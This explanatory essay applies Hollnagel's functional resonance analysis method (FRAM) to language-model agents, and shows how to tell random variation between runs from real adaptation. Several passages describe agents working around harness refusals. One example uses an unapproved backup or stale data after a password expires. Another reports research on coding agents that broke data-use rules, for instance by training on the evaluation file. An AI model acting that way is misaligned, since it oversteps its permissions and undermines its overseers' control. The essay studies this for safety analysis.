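# Language-model agents as adaptive performers in resilience engineering and the functional resonance analysis method (FRAM)

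## Background on FRAM, resilience engineering and language-model agents

The functional resonance analysis method (FRAM) describes how people, organisations and machines carry out work together. It covers which activities the work takes, how each one depends on the others, and how much the results vary from one occasion to the next. The safety researcher Erik Hollnagel developed it in the early 2000s, at first for investigating accidents, and analysts now also use it to study ordinary work. By default, they treat the people and organisations in a FRAM model as variable and the machines as stable. Language-model agents fit that default badly because they improvise. An agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools, such as a command line or a web browser, and chooses each action based on what the last one returned. If one route fails, it often tries another.

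### Resilience engineering and two ideas of safety

FRAM belongs to the same school of thought as resilience engineering, the branch of safety research concerned with how organisations cope with surprise. Fourteen researchers met for the field's first symposium in Söderköping, Sweden, in October 2004, and people in the field have since studied hospitals, power plants, air traffic control and software operations. Their central claim is that safety comes partly from people adjusting their work to conditions that procedures don't cover. Rules and barriers deal with hazards that someone anticipated, so when something else happens, a person has to notice it and do the job differently.

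The field usually labels this contrast Safety-I and Safety-II. *From Safety-I to Safety-II* (2013), a white paper from the European air-traffic organisation EUROCONTROL, compares the two views. Safety-I defines safety as having as few things as possible go wrong. Managers who hold this view assume that each part of a system either works or fails, so they respond to a failure by looking for the cause, then removing it or adding a barrier. Safety-II defines safety as having as many things as possible go right under changing conditions. If one operation in 10,000 fails, a Safety-I analyst studies that failure, while a Safety-II analyst also studies how the other 9,999 succeeded.

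EUROCONTROL's answer is that people kept adjusting, and its argument relies on two further terms. Work-as-imagined is the job as managers, designers and procedure writers picture it under normal conditions. Work-as-done is what people actually do under the conditions of the day. *From Safety-I to Safety-II* (Hollnagel, Wears and Braithwaite, 2015), the health-care version of the paper, shows how wide the gap can be. Some publicly funded health systems have more than 2,000 policies technically in force, and staff who tried to apply all of them all the time would bring the system to a halt. An emergency doctor who worked through a guideline of fifty-odd pages for every patient with a headache would have almost no time left to treat anyone.

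It is less clear how far this argument holds. A low accident rate could come from people adjusting well, from good equipment or from good rules, and we cannot tell these apart from the rate alone. The two white papers are also hard to reconcile on how much adjustment aviation needs. EUROCONTROL considers air traffic management too complex to prescribe in detail, while Hollnagel and colleagues count aviation among the well-engineered industries where little adjustment is needed. Both want to keep Safety-I methods where they work and to combine Safety-I with Safety-II.

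Machines have a modest role in the theory. Engineers design technology to vary little or not at all, EUROCONTROL notes, and such technology runs reliably only while its surroundings stay stable. People absorb the remaining variation. An agent that revises its own plan when a command fails absorbs some of that variation itself, and the theory does not readily account for a machine that does this.

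### The four principles of FRAM

*The Functional Resonance Analysis Method* (Hollnagel, 2018), a practical handbook, bases the method on four principles. The first is the equivalence of successes and failures, which means that both happen in much the same way. An investigator who accepts this begins by modelling the activity when it goes well, and only then asks why it went differently on the day of the accident.

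Under FRAM's principle of approximate adjustments, working conditions never quite match the specification, so individuals, groups and organisations adjust what they do. Because time, information and materials are limited, these adjustments are only roughly right. They are usually close enough, because people mostly know what to expect from one another and compensate. *The Four Basic Principles of the FRAM*, a page on the method's official website, attributes both successes and failures to the resulting variability.

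Under FRAM's principle of emergence, one function's variability is rarely large enough to cause an accident, or even to count as a malfunction, but the variability of several functions can combine into an outcome far out of proportion to any one of them. An analyst who looks for a broken part to explain such an outcome will not find one.

Hollnagel calls that combination functional resonance, by analogy with physics. ICAO's *FRAM* (2024), guidance from the United Nations agency for civil aviation, gives the example of soldiers who march in step across a suspension bridge and set it swaying, though each footfall is slight. In a FRAM model, the footfalls correspond to everyday variations in how functions turn out, which can amplify or damp one another. Hollnagel avoids the physicists' term "stochastic resonance", which depends on random noise, because he argues that people behave with some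 regularity, including in how they respond to the unexpected and to each other. An agent's variation may not be regular in the same way, so an analyst has to test whether it is.

### Functions, aspects and a pot of coffee

A FRAM model consists of functions. A function is something that has to be done to reach a result, whoever or whatever does it, and the analyst names it with a verb. Hollnagel sorts functions into human, organisational and technological ones. His examples of technical systems include a washing machine and an "intelligent" assistant.

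ICAO introduces FRAM with the example of making coffee, which takes seven functions: grind the beans, place the filter in the coffee maker, place the powder in the filter, boil water, pour the water on the powder, let the coffee percolate, and enjoy the coffee break. The diagram shows each function as a hexagon, with one of six aspects at each corner. The table covers the function "to pour water on the coffee powder" and adds entries where ICAO's example has none.

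| Aspect | Meaning | Example for pouring the water |
|---|---|---|
| Input | What starts the function, or what the function transforms | Boiling water |
| Output | The result, which other functions can use | Water poured |
| Precondition | What must be true before the function can begin | Powder in the filter |
| Resource | What the function needs or consumes while it runs | The kettle |
| Control | What guides or regulates the function | A recipe that gives the amount of water |
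| Time | When the function should happen, or for how long | Pour within a minute of boiling |

Input and precondition are easy to confuse. Powder in the filter is a precondition because it makes pouring possible, but only the input starts the pouring. ICAO compares the logic to a line of computer code, because a function runs if all the aspects are present and meet expectations, and otherwise waits. Analysts need not fill in all six aspects for every function, but a model with only inputs and outputs is an ordinary flow chart.

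Two functions are coupled when the analyst enters the same item as the output of one and as an input, precondition, resource, control or time condition of the other, so nobody draws the connections by hand. Every such condition of a function under study must be the output of another function, which forces the analyst to keep adding functions. In Hollnagel's cup-noodle exercise, for example, the instruction to wait two to three minutes needs a source, so the analyst adds a function that nobody had listed, "to read the instructions".

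An analyst could in principle keep adding functions to a model forever, so FRAM distinguishes foreground functions from background functions. A foreground function is one whose variability may affect the outcome under study. The analyst assumes that background functions, typically staffing levels and written instructions, stay constant during the activity, and so does not need to describe their conditions. Instructions can be constant in this sense and still be wrong. If the analyst later suspects that a background function does vary, it moves to the foreground and the model grows.

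The finished model contains all the couplings that could occur. An instantiation is the model run for one concrete situation, with only the couplings that occur there. For example, a model of making coffee may include grinding the beans, but an instantiation for a morning when someone uses ready-ground coffee leaves out the couplings that involve grinding.

### The four steps of an analysis

The first step is the one just described: identify the functions and describe their aspects.

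In the second step, the analyst describes how each function's output may vary, chiefly in timing and precision. An output can come too early, on time, too late or not at all. It is precise if it meets the needs of the next function, acceptable if the next function can use it after some adjustment, and imprecise if it is incomplete, wrong or misleading, so that someone has to check or interpret it first. Precision depends on what the next function needs, so the same crooked filter might work in one coffee maker and spoil the coffee in another. Variability can come from within the function, from the working environment, or from couplings with upstream functions, which Hollnagel considers the main source.

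The third step is to look for functional resonance in an instantiation. In ICAO's example, someone places the filter badly, so the output "filter in place" is imprecise. The next functions depend on that output, and the filter and powder may fall when the person adds the powder and pours the water. Usually they don't, because the person glances at the filter and straightens it. This adjustment damps the variation before it spreads to later functions. Suppose, though, that the water has also boiled early and the person, in a hurry, pours without looking. A crooked filter or early water is usually harmless alone, but here they combine to spill the grounds on the worktop, even though no component is defective.

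The fourth step is to manage the variability by damping what leads to bad results and strengthening what leads to good ones. In the kitchen, this could mean using a filter holder that fits only one way, or protecting the habit of looking. A strict rule against touching the filter once it is in place would reduce variability, but it would also forbid the correction that normally saves the coffee.

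ICAO warns that FRAM takes a lot of time, needs detailed information about the system, and works better for systems already in operation than for those still being designed. The 2018 handbook is mostly qualitative because there was no accepted way to quantify variability, though later extensions offer some methods. Two competent teams could also draw different models of the same work. Despite these limits, *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) has already applied FRAM to a coding agent inside a generic AI company.

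### How a language-model agent works

A language model takes in text and produces more text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of one. At each step, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the software then usually draws one according to those probabilities, which is called sampling. Sampling is one reason why two runs of the same task can differ. On its own, the model can only produce text. It becomes an agent when developers give it tools and run it in a loop. *Software Engineering for LLM-Based Agents* (2026) describes agents as combining model-generated decisions, tool use and feedback from the environment to carry out a task.

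*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the cycle that OpenAI's coding agent runs through. The software assembles a prompt from its instructions, a list of the available tools and the user's request, and sends it to the model. The model returns either an answer or a tool call, for instance to list the files in a folder. If it returns a tool call, the software executes it, appends the result to the prompt and queries the model again. The cycle ends when the model returns a message with no tool call.

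Anthropic's *How the agent loop works*, documentation for developers who build on the company's Claude models, gives an example. A user asks the agent to fix the failing tests in one file. The agent runs the test suite, and three tests fail. It reads the source file and the test file, edits the source, and runs the tests again. All three pass, and the agent reports that it has finished. No programmer specified this sequence in advance. If the first run had shown a missing package instead of three failures, the agent would probably have done something else next. Developers can cap the number of cycles or the money spent, but by default neither has a limit.

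Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, write the loop as a chain:

Sᵣ → Yᵣ → Aᵣ → Oᵣ → Sᵣ₊₁

Here *S* is the state at round *r*, *Y* the text the model generates, *A* the action the software reads from that text, and *O* the observation returned. The state has five parts: the user's goal, the conversation so far, memory or retrieved documents, the available tools, and the environment. For an agent handling a refund dispute, the state would include the refund policy, the tools for looking up orders and issuing credits, and the current contents of the order database. The observation depends on both the action and the environment, so the same lookup can return something different an hour later. An agent's behaviour may therefore change because the environment changed or because the model sampled different text, and the cause cannot be identified from the behaviour alone.

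The model's context window limits how much text it can process at once, including both input and output. Instructions, tool descriptions, earlier messages and tool results all take up space in the window, and one large file can use thousands of tokens. When the window is nearly full, the software compacts the conversation by replacing the older part with a summary. Anthropic warns that specific instructions from early in a session may be lost in this process, and advises developers to put lasting rules in a file that the software inserts into every request.

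Compaction can change which functions an analyst treats as background in a FRAM model. Hollnagel gives the written instruction as a standard example of something that stays constant during a task and therefore counts as a background function. This is reasonable for a human worker with instructions on paper. In a long agent session, however, compaction can cut the instruction that reaches the model to half a line or remove it, even though the user's original message is unchanged. The analyst would then have to treat the supply of instructions as a foreground function.

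Ordinary software around the model supplies the context, runs the tools and enforces permissions. Raschka, in *Components of A Coding Agent*, calls this software the harness and reserves "agent" for the decision loop driven by the model, whereas Bolin uses the two words for the same thing. The distinction matters in a safety analysis because the harness controls which of the model's requests take effect. In Anthropic's version, developers can approve some tools in advance, block others, and choose a mode for the rest. One mode lets the agent explore and plan but requires approval for every file edit. Another blocks anything the developer has not approved beforehand, a third leaves the decision to a separate model, and a fourth, which Anthropic recommends only for isolated environments, skips nearly all the checks. Such limits may not cover every tool. In OpenAI's agent, the sandbox, a restricted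 area for running commands, covers only the built-in command-line tool, and tools from other suppliers have to enforce their own restrictions.

The loop continues when the harness refuses a request. The model receives the refusal as the result of its tool call, just as it would receive a file's contents or an error message. According to Anthropic, it then typically tries a different approach or reports that it could not proceed. If a developer blocks one command, the agent may therefore look for another route with its remaining tools.

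## What FRAM assumes about people, organisations and machines

The FRAM Model Visualiser, a free program for drawing FRAM models, lists four options for a function's type: technological, human, organisational and undefined. Users have to set the type before they can describe how a function might vary, and changing it back to "undefined" erases the description (Hollnagel and Hill, 2020, *Instructions for use of the FRAM Model Visualiser (FMV)*). Anyone who models a language-model agent in the program must therefore decide what kind of performer it is before recording anything about its variability.

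### The three types and their defaults

Hollnagel sorts functions by who or what performs them. Machines, including information technology, perform technological functions. Individuals and small groups perform human functions, such as triaging a patient. Larger, explicitly organised groups perform organisational functions, as when an emergency room treats incoming patients. Organisations consist of people, but Hollnagel treats an organisational function as something the system does, on a different level from the work of its members.

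Hollnagel describes the default variability of each type of function by its frequency (how quickly performance changes) and amplitude (how large the differences are). Human functions vary with high frequency and large amplitude, because people respond quickly, especially to one another, and may do the same job much better or much worse than last time. Organisational functions vary with low frequency but large amplitude. For example, a hospital might keep one staffing policy for years and then replace it, with large effects on every ward. Technological functions have no significant variability by default, because engineers design them to be predictable and reliable.

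Hollnagel also lists typical sources of variability, both internal to the function and external to it.

| Type | Default | Internal sources | External sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technological | No significant variability | Workings too complicated for anyone to know fully; wear of physical parts | Poor maintenance, conditions outside the design specification, faulty sensors, overloading, misuse |
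| Human | High frequency, large amplitude | Fatigue, stress, daily rhythms, illness; personality, cognitive style, biased judgement | Peer pressure, unspoken norms, the organisation's expectations and standards, commercial and political considerations |
| Organisational | Low frequency, large amplitude | Quality of communication, differences in authority, confidence, culture, organisational memory | Customers, regulators, commercial pressure, supply of resources and spare parts, weather |

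Most of the technological entries describe a machine that is worn out, neglected or misused. None describes a machine that does its job differently because circumstances have changed. But fatigue and bias in people are not adjustments either, so the table alone does not show that people adjust and machines don't. Hollnagel makes that claim elsewhere in the handbook.

The defaults also affect what an analyst expects in a particular scenario. Potential variability is how a function's output might vary under different conditions, and actual variability is how the analyst should expect it to vary under the given ones. Hollnagel assumes that a machine's potential variability does not become actual while operating conditions are nominal, meaning that they match the design. For people and organisations, he assumes that it does become actual unless working conditions are ideal. An analyst therefore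 includes variation in the nurse who programs an infusion pump by default, but includes variation in the pump itself only for a specific reason, such as a failing battery.

The rule about nominal conditions does not hold for an agent, because its runs differ even when nothing is worn, overloaded or out of specification. The sampling that causes these differences is part of normal operation.

### Varying and adjusting

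The scheme combines two assumptions that are easy to confuse. The variability assumption covers how much and how fast a function's output varies, while the adjustment assumption covers who changes the way they work to suit the conditions. Hollnagel sets out the defaults for variability in the instructions for FRAM's second step. He discusses adjustment under the principle of approximate adjustments, where he attributes it to individuals, groups and organisations. Machines are not on that list or in the earlier version in his 2008 slides, *From FRAM (Functional Resonance Accident Model) to FRAM (Functional Resonance Analysis Method)*. One reason the handbook gives for why nobody can specify such work in full detail is that neither humans nor organisations are "machines".

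The two assumptions usually hold together for people, whose output varies partly because they adjust. Software engineers who use FRAM have inherited both assumptions. A paper on code review in the *Proceedings of the 20th International Overture Workshop* (2022) sorts activities by performer and states that human activities often depart further from their original plans than technological ones, and organisational activities further still. This description covers both slips and sensible responses to problems.

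A noisy machine violates only the assumption about variability. For example, the reading on a kitchen scale may vary by a few grams, but not in response to anything that matters to the cook, who can weigh the flour three times and take the average.

A machine that improvises breaks both assumptions. Suppose an agent has to fetch this month's sales figure from a database, finds that its password has expired, and uses last month's figure from an old report. The output is less precise than usual because the agent responded to an obstacle while still pursuing the task. Anthropic describes its own agent behaving in a similar way after a tool call was refused.

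The distinction between noise and adjustment matters most when the analyst decides what to do about the variation. Averaging or repeating the measurement damps noise and takes only time. Damping an adjustment can remove a correction that the work needed to succeed, such as the glance at a crooked coffee filter. Colleagues also cope differently with noise and adjustments. According to Hollnagel, people in a stable workplace can usually assume that earlier steps followed established practice, and over time their adjustments come to match one another. A cook can get used to a scale that is a few grams out, but an accountant who receives last month's figure under this month's heading has no reason to suspect it.

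An agent could also adjust how it works without appearing variable in the model. Hollnagel asks analysts to record the variability of a function's output, because variation inside the function that doesn't affect the output is in principle unimportant. An agent that reached the correct figure by a different method and delivered it on time would therefore look stable. If it changed a shared file in the process, that change would appear in the model only if the analyst knew about it and entered it as another output.

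A thermostat is a borderline case. It measures the temperature and switches the heating on or off, so in a loose sense it adjusts to conditions to reach a goal, but its designer chose both the condition and the response. Slater and Hill allow for such devices in *Quantifying human factors in complex sociotechnical systems using the FRAM*, where they write that human functions can adapt to variability in a way that technological functions normally cannot "unless designed in". It is hard to say whether this exception covers an agent, because its developers designed the loop and the tools but not the decision to use last month's report.

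### How nurses adjust in intensive care

One example of adjustment in practice is how hospital staff give drugs through a drip. Furniss, Nelson and colleagues (2020), in *Using FRAM to explore sources of performance variability in intravenous infusion administration*, studied this work in a 20-bed intensive care unit in the English Midlands. The team included clinicians from the unit and met roughly once a month between September 2018 and May 2019. Its model has 38 functions.

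In the prescribed sequence, a doctor writes a prescription, a nurse prepares the drug, a second nurse checks it, and the first nurse starts the pump. In practice, the infusion sometimes starts before the prescription is written. In an emergency, the doctor gives the order aloud and writes it up later. If a continuous infusion is about to run out and no doctor is free to reorder it, the nurse may keep it going, expecting the order to come. Someone then has the extra task of making sure that the order is written.

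Nurses also have to decide which drug goes first. A very sick patient may need 10 to 20 infusions at once, but there are few lines into the bloodstream and some drugs cannot share a line, so nobody could carry out all the prescriptions exactly as written. Nurses may give a short infusion before a longer one, or run a drug faster than normal to free a line. They revise the order when the patient's condition changes, for example when a spike in blood sugar makes insulin urgent. They may use an access point in poor condition if delaying an urgent drug would be worse.

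The double check varies for a similar reason. Nurses are supposed to stay with their own patient but also have to check their colleagues' infusions, so they sometimes skip the check, do it together instead of independently, or do it after the infusion has started. How thorough they are depends largely on how risky the case seems. A trainee giving a high-risk drug gets a methodical check, while an experienced nurse giving a low-risk one may get a brief confirmation.

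The nurses' work varies with "high frequency and large amplitude", but more importantly, they are responding to specific problems, such as an occupied line or an absent doctor, while still trying to get the right drugs into the patient. The unit's equipment comes closer to the technological default. The pumps run at the rate, time and dose that nurses program, within limits from a built-in drug library, and the hospital buys some infusions ready-made so that preparation varies less.

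A pump whose flow rate drifted slightly would break only the variability assumption. But an agent scheduling the infusions might find every line occupied and run one drug faster to make room. That would be the same kind of adjustment the nurses make, yet an analyst following the defaults would expect the agent to behave like the pump.

Furniss and colleagues were more worried about technology that prevents adjustment. A system that released no drug without a written prescription would fit the official procedure but could be disastrous in an urgent case. Their study explains well why nurses depart from procedure, but it does not measure how often this helps or harms patients. It covers one unit. The clinicians who described the work were also investigators, and the team deliberately left out ordinary failures such as omitting a step.

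### How much depends on the label

The three categories follow a long tradition in safety studies, and Hollnagel keeps them mainly for practical reasons, without claiming any deep theoretical insight. Analysts can override the default whenever they have reason to believe that a technology varies. Hollnagel gives one such reason for software, which is often so complicated that nobody really knows how it works, and this is clearly true of language models too.

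The type also affects the later steps of the analysis less than one might expect. In the Visualiser, users describe an output by its timing and precision for all three types. If one analyst labelled an agent "technological" and another labelled it "human", they could still agree that its output is often late and imprecise, and trace the same effects through the model. Functions of any type can also be in the foreground, which is where Carlucci and colleagues put their coding agent.

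However, overriding the default in this way corrects only the assumption about variability. Calling software variable because its workings are obscure treats it as a noisy machine. It does not lead the analyst to ask which obstacles an agent responds to, what it substitutes when something is missing, or whether the substitute serves the user's goal.

The default also affects what analysts pay attention to. Hollnagel concludes from it that the variability of human and organisational functions is "of most interest". FRAM studies are slow, so functions of less interest are likely to get less time. As a memory aid, the Visualiser's variability panel displays typical sources of variability for the chosen function type, such as maintenance and overloading for a technological function. The handbook's suggested interview questions would be more useful for an agent, since they cover how workers adjust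 to different conditions and what they do when information is missing. But these questions are for the people who do the work, and an analyst who regards the agent as equipment will probably put them to its users, who may not know what it did.

There is only indirect published evidence that the default affects what analysts pay attention to. *Framing the FRAM* (Patriarca, Di Gravio and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 193 publications on the method. One of them modelled aircraft accidents in which the autopilot had surprised the crew, yet the 11 conditions it defined were ones that can affect human performance. Focusing on people may have been reasonable for an autopilot whose responses engineers had fixed in advance, but it would be a poor choice for a machine that works out its own response.

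Some people in the FRAM community still hold the adjustment assumption explicitly. Slater (2025), in *The FRAM Function as a Turing Machine*, compares a FRAM function to an automaton, a formal machine with a set of inputs *I*, a set of outputs *O*, a set of internal states *S* and two rules:

λ: S × I → S

δ: S × I → O

The rule λ takes the current state and input and gives the next state, while δ takes the same pair and gives the output. The same state and input always lead to the same output, which is close to a mathematical version of FRAM's default for technology. Slater considers this too rigid for people, whose actions are adaptive and depend on context. He also warns against crediting machines with "a level of adaptability and nuance they do not inherently possess".

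Mathematically, the contrast is not so sharp. An automaton with enough internal states can store the result of a failed attempt and act differently on the next one. An agent is software running on an ordinary computer, which we can also describe as an automaton if we count the random numbers used for sampling as inputs. Since an automaton may or may not adjust, we have to look at what it does to find out.

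### Machines as cognitive systems

Hollnagel and David Woods, who founded cognitive systems engineering, had already defined adaptive systems by what they do. Their field studies people and the machines they work with as a single unit. In *Joint Cognitive Systems* (2005), they define a cognitive system as one that can "modify its behaviour on the basis of experience" in ways that serve particular "anti-entropic ends". "Anti-entropic" roughly means creating or keeping order where things would otherwise become disordered. Bade (2008), in *Cognitive systems*, quotes the definition from page 22. Baxter (2011), in *Cognitive Systems Engineering*, gives nearly the same definition but writes "needs" instead of "ends".

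A cognitive system is one that can control what it does. On a web page about the field, Hollnagel includes humans, organisations and "certain kinds of machines or artefacts". A joint cognitive system is two or more systems considered together, at least one of which is a cognitive system. A nurse with an infusion pump is a joint cognitive system because the nurse is a cognitive system. If a language-model agent qualifies as a cognitive system, then an agent with a database is a joint cognitive system, even with no person involved.

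The two researchers' original definition, from 1983, is harder to apply than their 2005 one. As Slater quotes it, a cognitive system manipulates symbols, uses knowledge of the world, can view a problem in more than one way, and plans using knowledge about itself. To apply this to an agent, an analyst would first have to decide what the language model knows, including about itself. The 2005 definition requires only a change in behaviour that results from experience and serves an end. Hollnagel adds that it is practical to describe cognitive systems as if they had a purpose, so the analyst need not decide whether a machine really wants anything.

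Whether an agent meets the 2005 definition depends on what counts as experience. Agents qualify if experience includes what happens within a session, because the result of a failed command goes into the prompt and can change the next action. The case is weaker if experience means lasting learning, such as a nurse remembering on Tuesday that a cupboard was locked on Monday. The model normally stays the same between sessions, and a new session starts afresh unless the developers have provided some form of memory.

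The definition sets no minimum period, so the more generous reading seems fair. It is also easy to meet, and even a simple device that switches to a second cable when the first one fails might qualify. A machine that counts as a cognitive system in this sense can adjust, but it does not necessarily adjust well.

Hollnagel and Woods had doubts about this themselves. In a passage Bade quotes on adaptive interfaces (software that changes its behaviour to suit the user), they argue that people adapt to one another successfully because each person is a good model of the others. They thought artefacts were not good models of their users and were unlikely to become so "for the foreseeable future", so machine adaptation might work in narrow, well-understood tasks but would fail as a general remedy. Language models have weakened that premise, since they handle ordinary requests far more flexibly than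 the software of 2005. The objection still applies whenever an agent misjudges what its user wants. In the sales example, the agent may have treated any recent figure as good enough when the accountant needed this month's.

The definition fills a gap in FRAM's account of machines by allowing for machines that adjust. Patriarca and colleagues describe a study that has already combined the two bodies of theory to analyse how pilots and cockpit equipment set an aircraft's speed. But the definition contains nothing about frequency or amplitude, and "cognitive system" is not one of the Visualiser's four options.

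## Telling random variation from purposeful adjustment

Agents behave differently from run to run even when the task and its surroundings stay the same, so a single run can't show whether an agent is adjusting to an obstacle. For example, an agent might use last month's sales figure after a password has expired, but it might also do so occasionally when the password works. Before analysts call a change in behavior an adjustment, they need to know how much random variation to expect.

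### Why identical runs differ

Some of the variation comes from sampling. The model gives each possible next token *i* a score *z*, and the software turns the scores into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

*T* is the temperature, a setting that controls how strongly the software favours high-scoring tokens. Suppose "search" scores 2.0, "check" scores 1.8, and no other token has a realistic chance. At a temperature of 1, the software picks "search" about 55% of the time. At 0.1 it does so about 88% of the time, and at 0 it always picks the higher-scoring token, a method called greedy decoding.

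Runs can differ even under greedy decoding, which should make them identical. Computers round numbers as they add them, so a sum can depend slightly on the order of the additions. A server handles many users' requests in batches, and the size of the batch can change that order. If two tokens have nearly equal scores, a rounding difference can determine which one scores higher. Willison, a software developer who writes about language models, quotes the AI company Thinking Machines, which considers variation in batch size, caused by changing server load, the main reason hosted models give different outputs.

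*Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) tested greedy decoding in 12 set-ups that varied in chip type, number of chips and batch size, and the outputs differed. According to the summary in *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026), accuracy on a set of competition maths problems varied by up to 9% and answer length by up to 9,000 tokens. Thinking Machines has written software that removes this variation on any one type of chip, but it slows the main calculations by about 20%.

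Tool results can also change between runs, and the harness may retrieve different documents or memories, in which case the model receives a different prompt. Developers can fix the seed, the starting value for the random numbers used in sampling, but Hydari and Iqbal point out that fixing it does not keep a web page unchanged or control how a hosted service groups its requests.

The agent loop then amplifies small differences, because everything the model has written so far affects what it writes next. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) describes a coding task in which an agent had to add a method to a class called Paginator. Two runs at temperature 0 were identical for 93 tokens, then one continued "Let me search for the Paginator class" and the other "Let me check the Django source code". The first run searched a single file, inserted the new code in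 the wrong place and failed. The second searched a whole directory, found the right place and succeeded. Both runs had the same model, instructions and code, although someone reading the two transcripts might conclude that the second agent had adapted its search to a difficult task.

### What studies of repeated runs have measured

Bjarnason and colleagues collected 60,000 runs of coding agents, with ten runs per task in each configuration. Runs of the same task typically diverged within the first 1% of their text. With one model, greedy decoding delayed the median divergence from token 5 to token 56 but did not prevent runs from diverging. One agent solved 34.4% of tasks on an average attempt. Given five attempts, it solved 52.9% at least once but only 15.5% every time.

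Overall scores can hide much of the variation between runs. *ReFold* (2026) ran several configurations of an agent twice on the same 50 tasks. One configuration solved 27 tasks in the first run and 24 in the second, but the result changed on 11 tasks, with seven lost and four gained. In *SaaS-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on business software, one model scored 0.80 on an expense-claim task in one run and 0.10 in another.

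Repeated runs of the same task can differ in the agent's actions as well as in the result. Mehta (2026), in *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, gave four models the same 200 questions ten times each and found an average of 2.3 to 4.2 different sequences of actions per ten runs, depending on the model. Models did better on questions where their actions were consistent, but the most consistent model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, still made 61% of its errors on questions where its actions hardly varied.

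*How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (Yagubyan, 2026) removed one source of variation by using simulated tools that always returned the same answer to the same request. Across 1,140 runs of six models, mostly from 2024 and 2025, the order in which agents used their tools had an average similarity of 0.87, where 1 means identical. The details they filled in, such as search terms and dates, were less stable, at 0.69. Agents were right 90.2% of the time where the order of tools was most stable and 61.2% where it was least stable, while differences in the details had no detectable effect on correctness. For a FRAM analyst, a changed search term therefore probably matters less than a skipped or added step. Vague requests increased the variation, so some apparently random variation may come from gaps in the agent's instructions.

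Gupta, Bhatia and Li (2026), in *Agentic Systems Need Multi-Run Evaluation*, studied where runs diverge in a working agent that answers questions about product documentation. They ran each of 739 questions ten times. The agent found the right page at least once for 69.4% of the questions, but in all ten runs for only 50.9%. In 43.9% of cases where two runs gave different answers, the first difference was in how the agent searched, often just in how many searches it launched at the start. In another 18%, the agent followed the same steps and only the final text differed. The exact shares depend on the researchers' cut-offs for calling two steps different.

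In *Agentic AI Process Observability*, Fournier, Limonad and David (2025) at IBM analyzed agents' logs with process mining, which reconstructs workflows from time-stamped records. They ran a team of three agents 290 times on the same calculation, 1 + 2 − 3 × 4 / 5, and looked for points where the runs branched. They call a branch intended if the developer's instructions ask for it, and unintended otherwise. The manager agent had instructions to delegate all calculations, yet in most runs it used the arithmetic tools itself, although nothing prevented it from delegating. An analyst who saw only one of these runs might have invented a reason for this, such as a slow response from another agent.

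Moshkovich, Mulian and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Black-Box Benchmarking*, ran another calculator agent five times on each of 50 problems. The workflow varied widely, with an average coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean) of 63%, but accuracy on plain arithmetic did not vary at all. The agent had no obstacle to get around, so its varied routes to the same answer are not evidence of flexibility.

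Agents also break rules occasionally for no visible reason. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) asked coding agents to improve a program that predicts flight delays in *Identical Runs, Different Results*. They ran six combinations of agent and model 52 times each, with the same prompt and budget and no added pressure. In 10 of the 312 runs, about 3%, the final program broke the rules on data use, for instance by training on the evaluation file. If an analyst blocked a tool and then saw 3% of runs break a rule, the block might not have caused the violations.

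### A test with repeated runs

The analyst chooses a behaviour to record, such as whether the agent takes an unapproved route, and runs the task many times under fixed conditions to get a baseline rate. The analyst then changes one condition, for example by making the approved tool return an error, repeats the runs and compares the new rate with the baseline.

Everything else has to stay fixed, including the model version, prompt, permissions and starting files. Hydari and Iqbal suggest freezing the text supplied to the model and replaying recorded tool outputs. The analyst should also undo any changes the agent made to files before starting the next run. The provider of a hosted model may change the service without notice, so it helps to alternate normal and blocked runs. If the normal runs all took place on Monday and the blocked runs on Friday, a difference between them could come from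 the provider's change rather than the block.

In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) measure an agent's accuracy under normal conditions and again with injected faults such as timeouts, then divide the second figure by the first. This ratio measures how well the agent maintains its performance under faults. A FRAM analyst also needs to record how the agent completed the task, because an agent that retried until the tool worked and one that copied the data from a restricted folder could get the same score.

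The law of total variance separates the two kinds of variation:

Var(Y) = E[Var(Y|C)] + Var(E[Y|C])

The variance of a behaviour *Y* across conditions *C* has two parts. The within-condition part, E[Var(Y|C)], is the average variance among runs under the same condition. The between-condition part, Var(E[Y|C]), is the variance in the average behaviour from one condition to another. If the analyst has held everything else fixed, the first part is random variation and the second is the agent's response to the change in condition.

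Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, split variance in the same way, but by task instead of by condition. On the hardest questions in one benchmark, differences between questions accounted for only about 30% of the variance in GPT-4o's results, and the other 70% came from repeated attempts at the same question. For the newer GPT-5, differences between questions accounted for about 63%, so the random share can vary a great deal between models.

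In an invented example, an agent has to fetch this month's sales figure from a database. It could also get the figure from a backup copy that it has no approval to use. The analyst runs the task 100 times with a working password and 100 times with an expired one, and sets *Y* to 1 if the agent uses the backup and 0 if it doesn't. For a yes-or-no behaviour with rate *p*, the variance is p(1 − p).

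| Condition | Runs that used the backup | Rate | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 3 of 100 | 0.03 | 0.03 × 0.97 = 0.0291 |
| Blocked | 41 of 100 | 0.41 | 0.41 × 0.59 = 0.2419 |

With equal weights, the overall rate is 0.22, and the calculation is:

Within conditions: ½ × 0.0291 + ½ × 0.2419 = 0.1355

Between conditions: ½ × (0.03 − 0.22)² + ½ × (0.41 − 0.22)² = 0.0361

Total: 0.1355 + 0.0361 = 0.1716

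The agent responds to the expired password, taking the unapproved route almost 14 times as often when it meets this obstacle. But the obstacle accounts for only 21% of the variance. The rest is between runs in the same condition, so nobody can reliably predict what the agent will do in any one blocked run.

The 21% also depends on weighting the two conditions equally. If the password expired in only one run in 20, the same two rates would give a between-condition share of about 15%. It is therefore best to report the rates alongside the decomposition.

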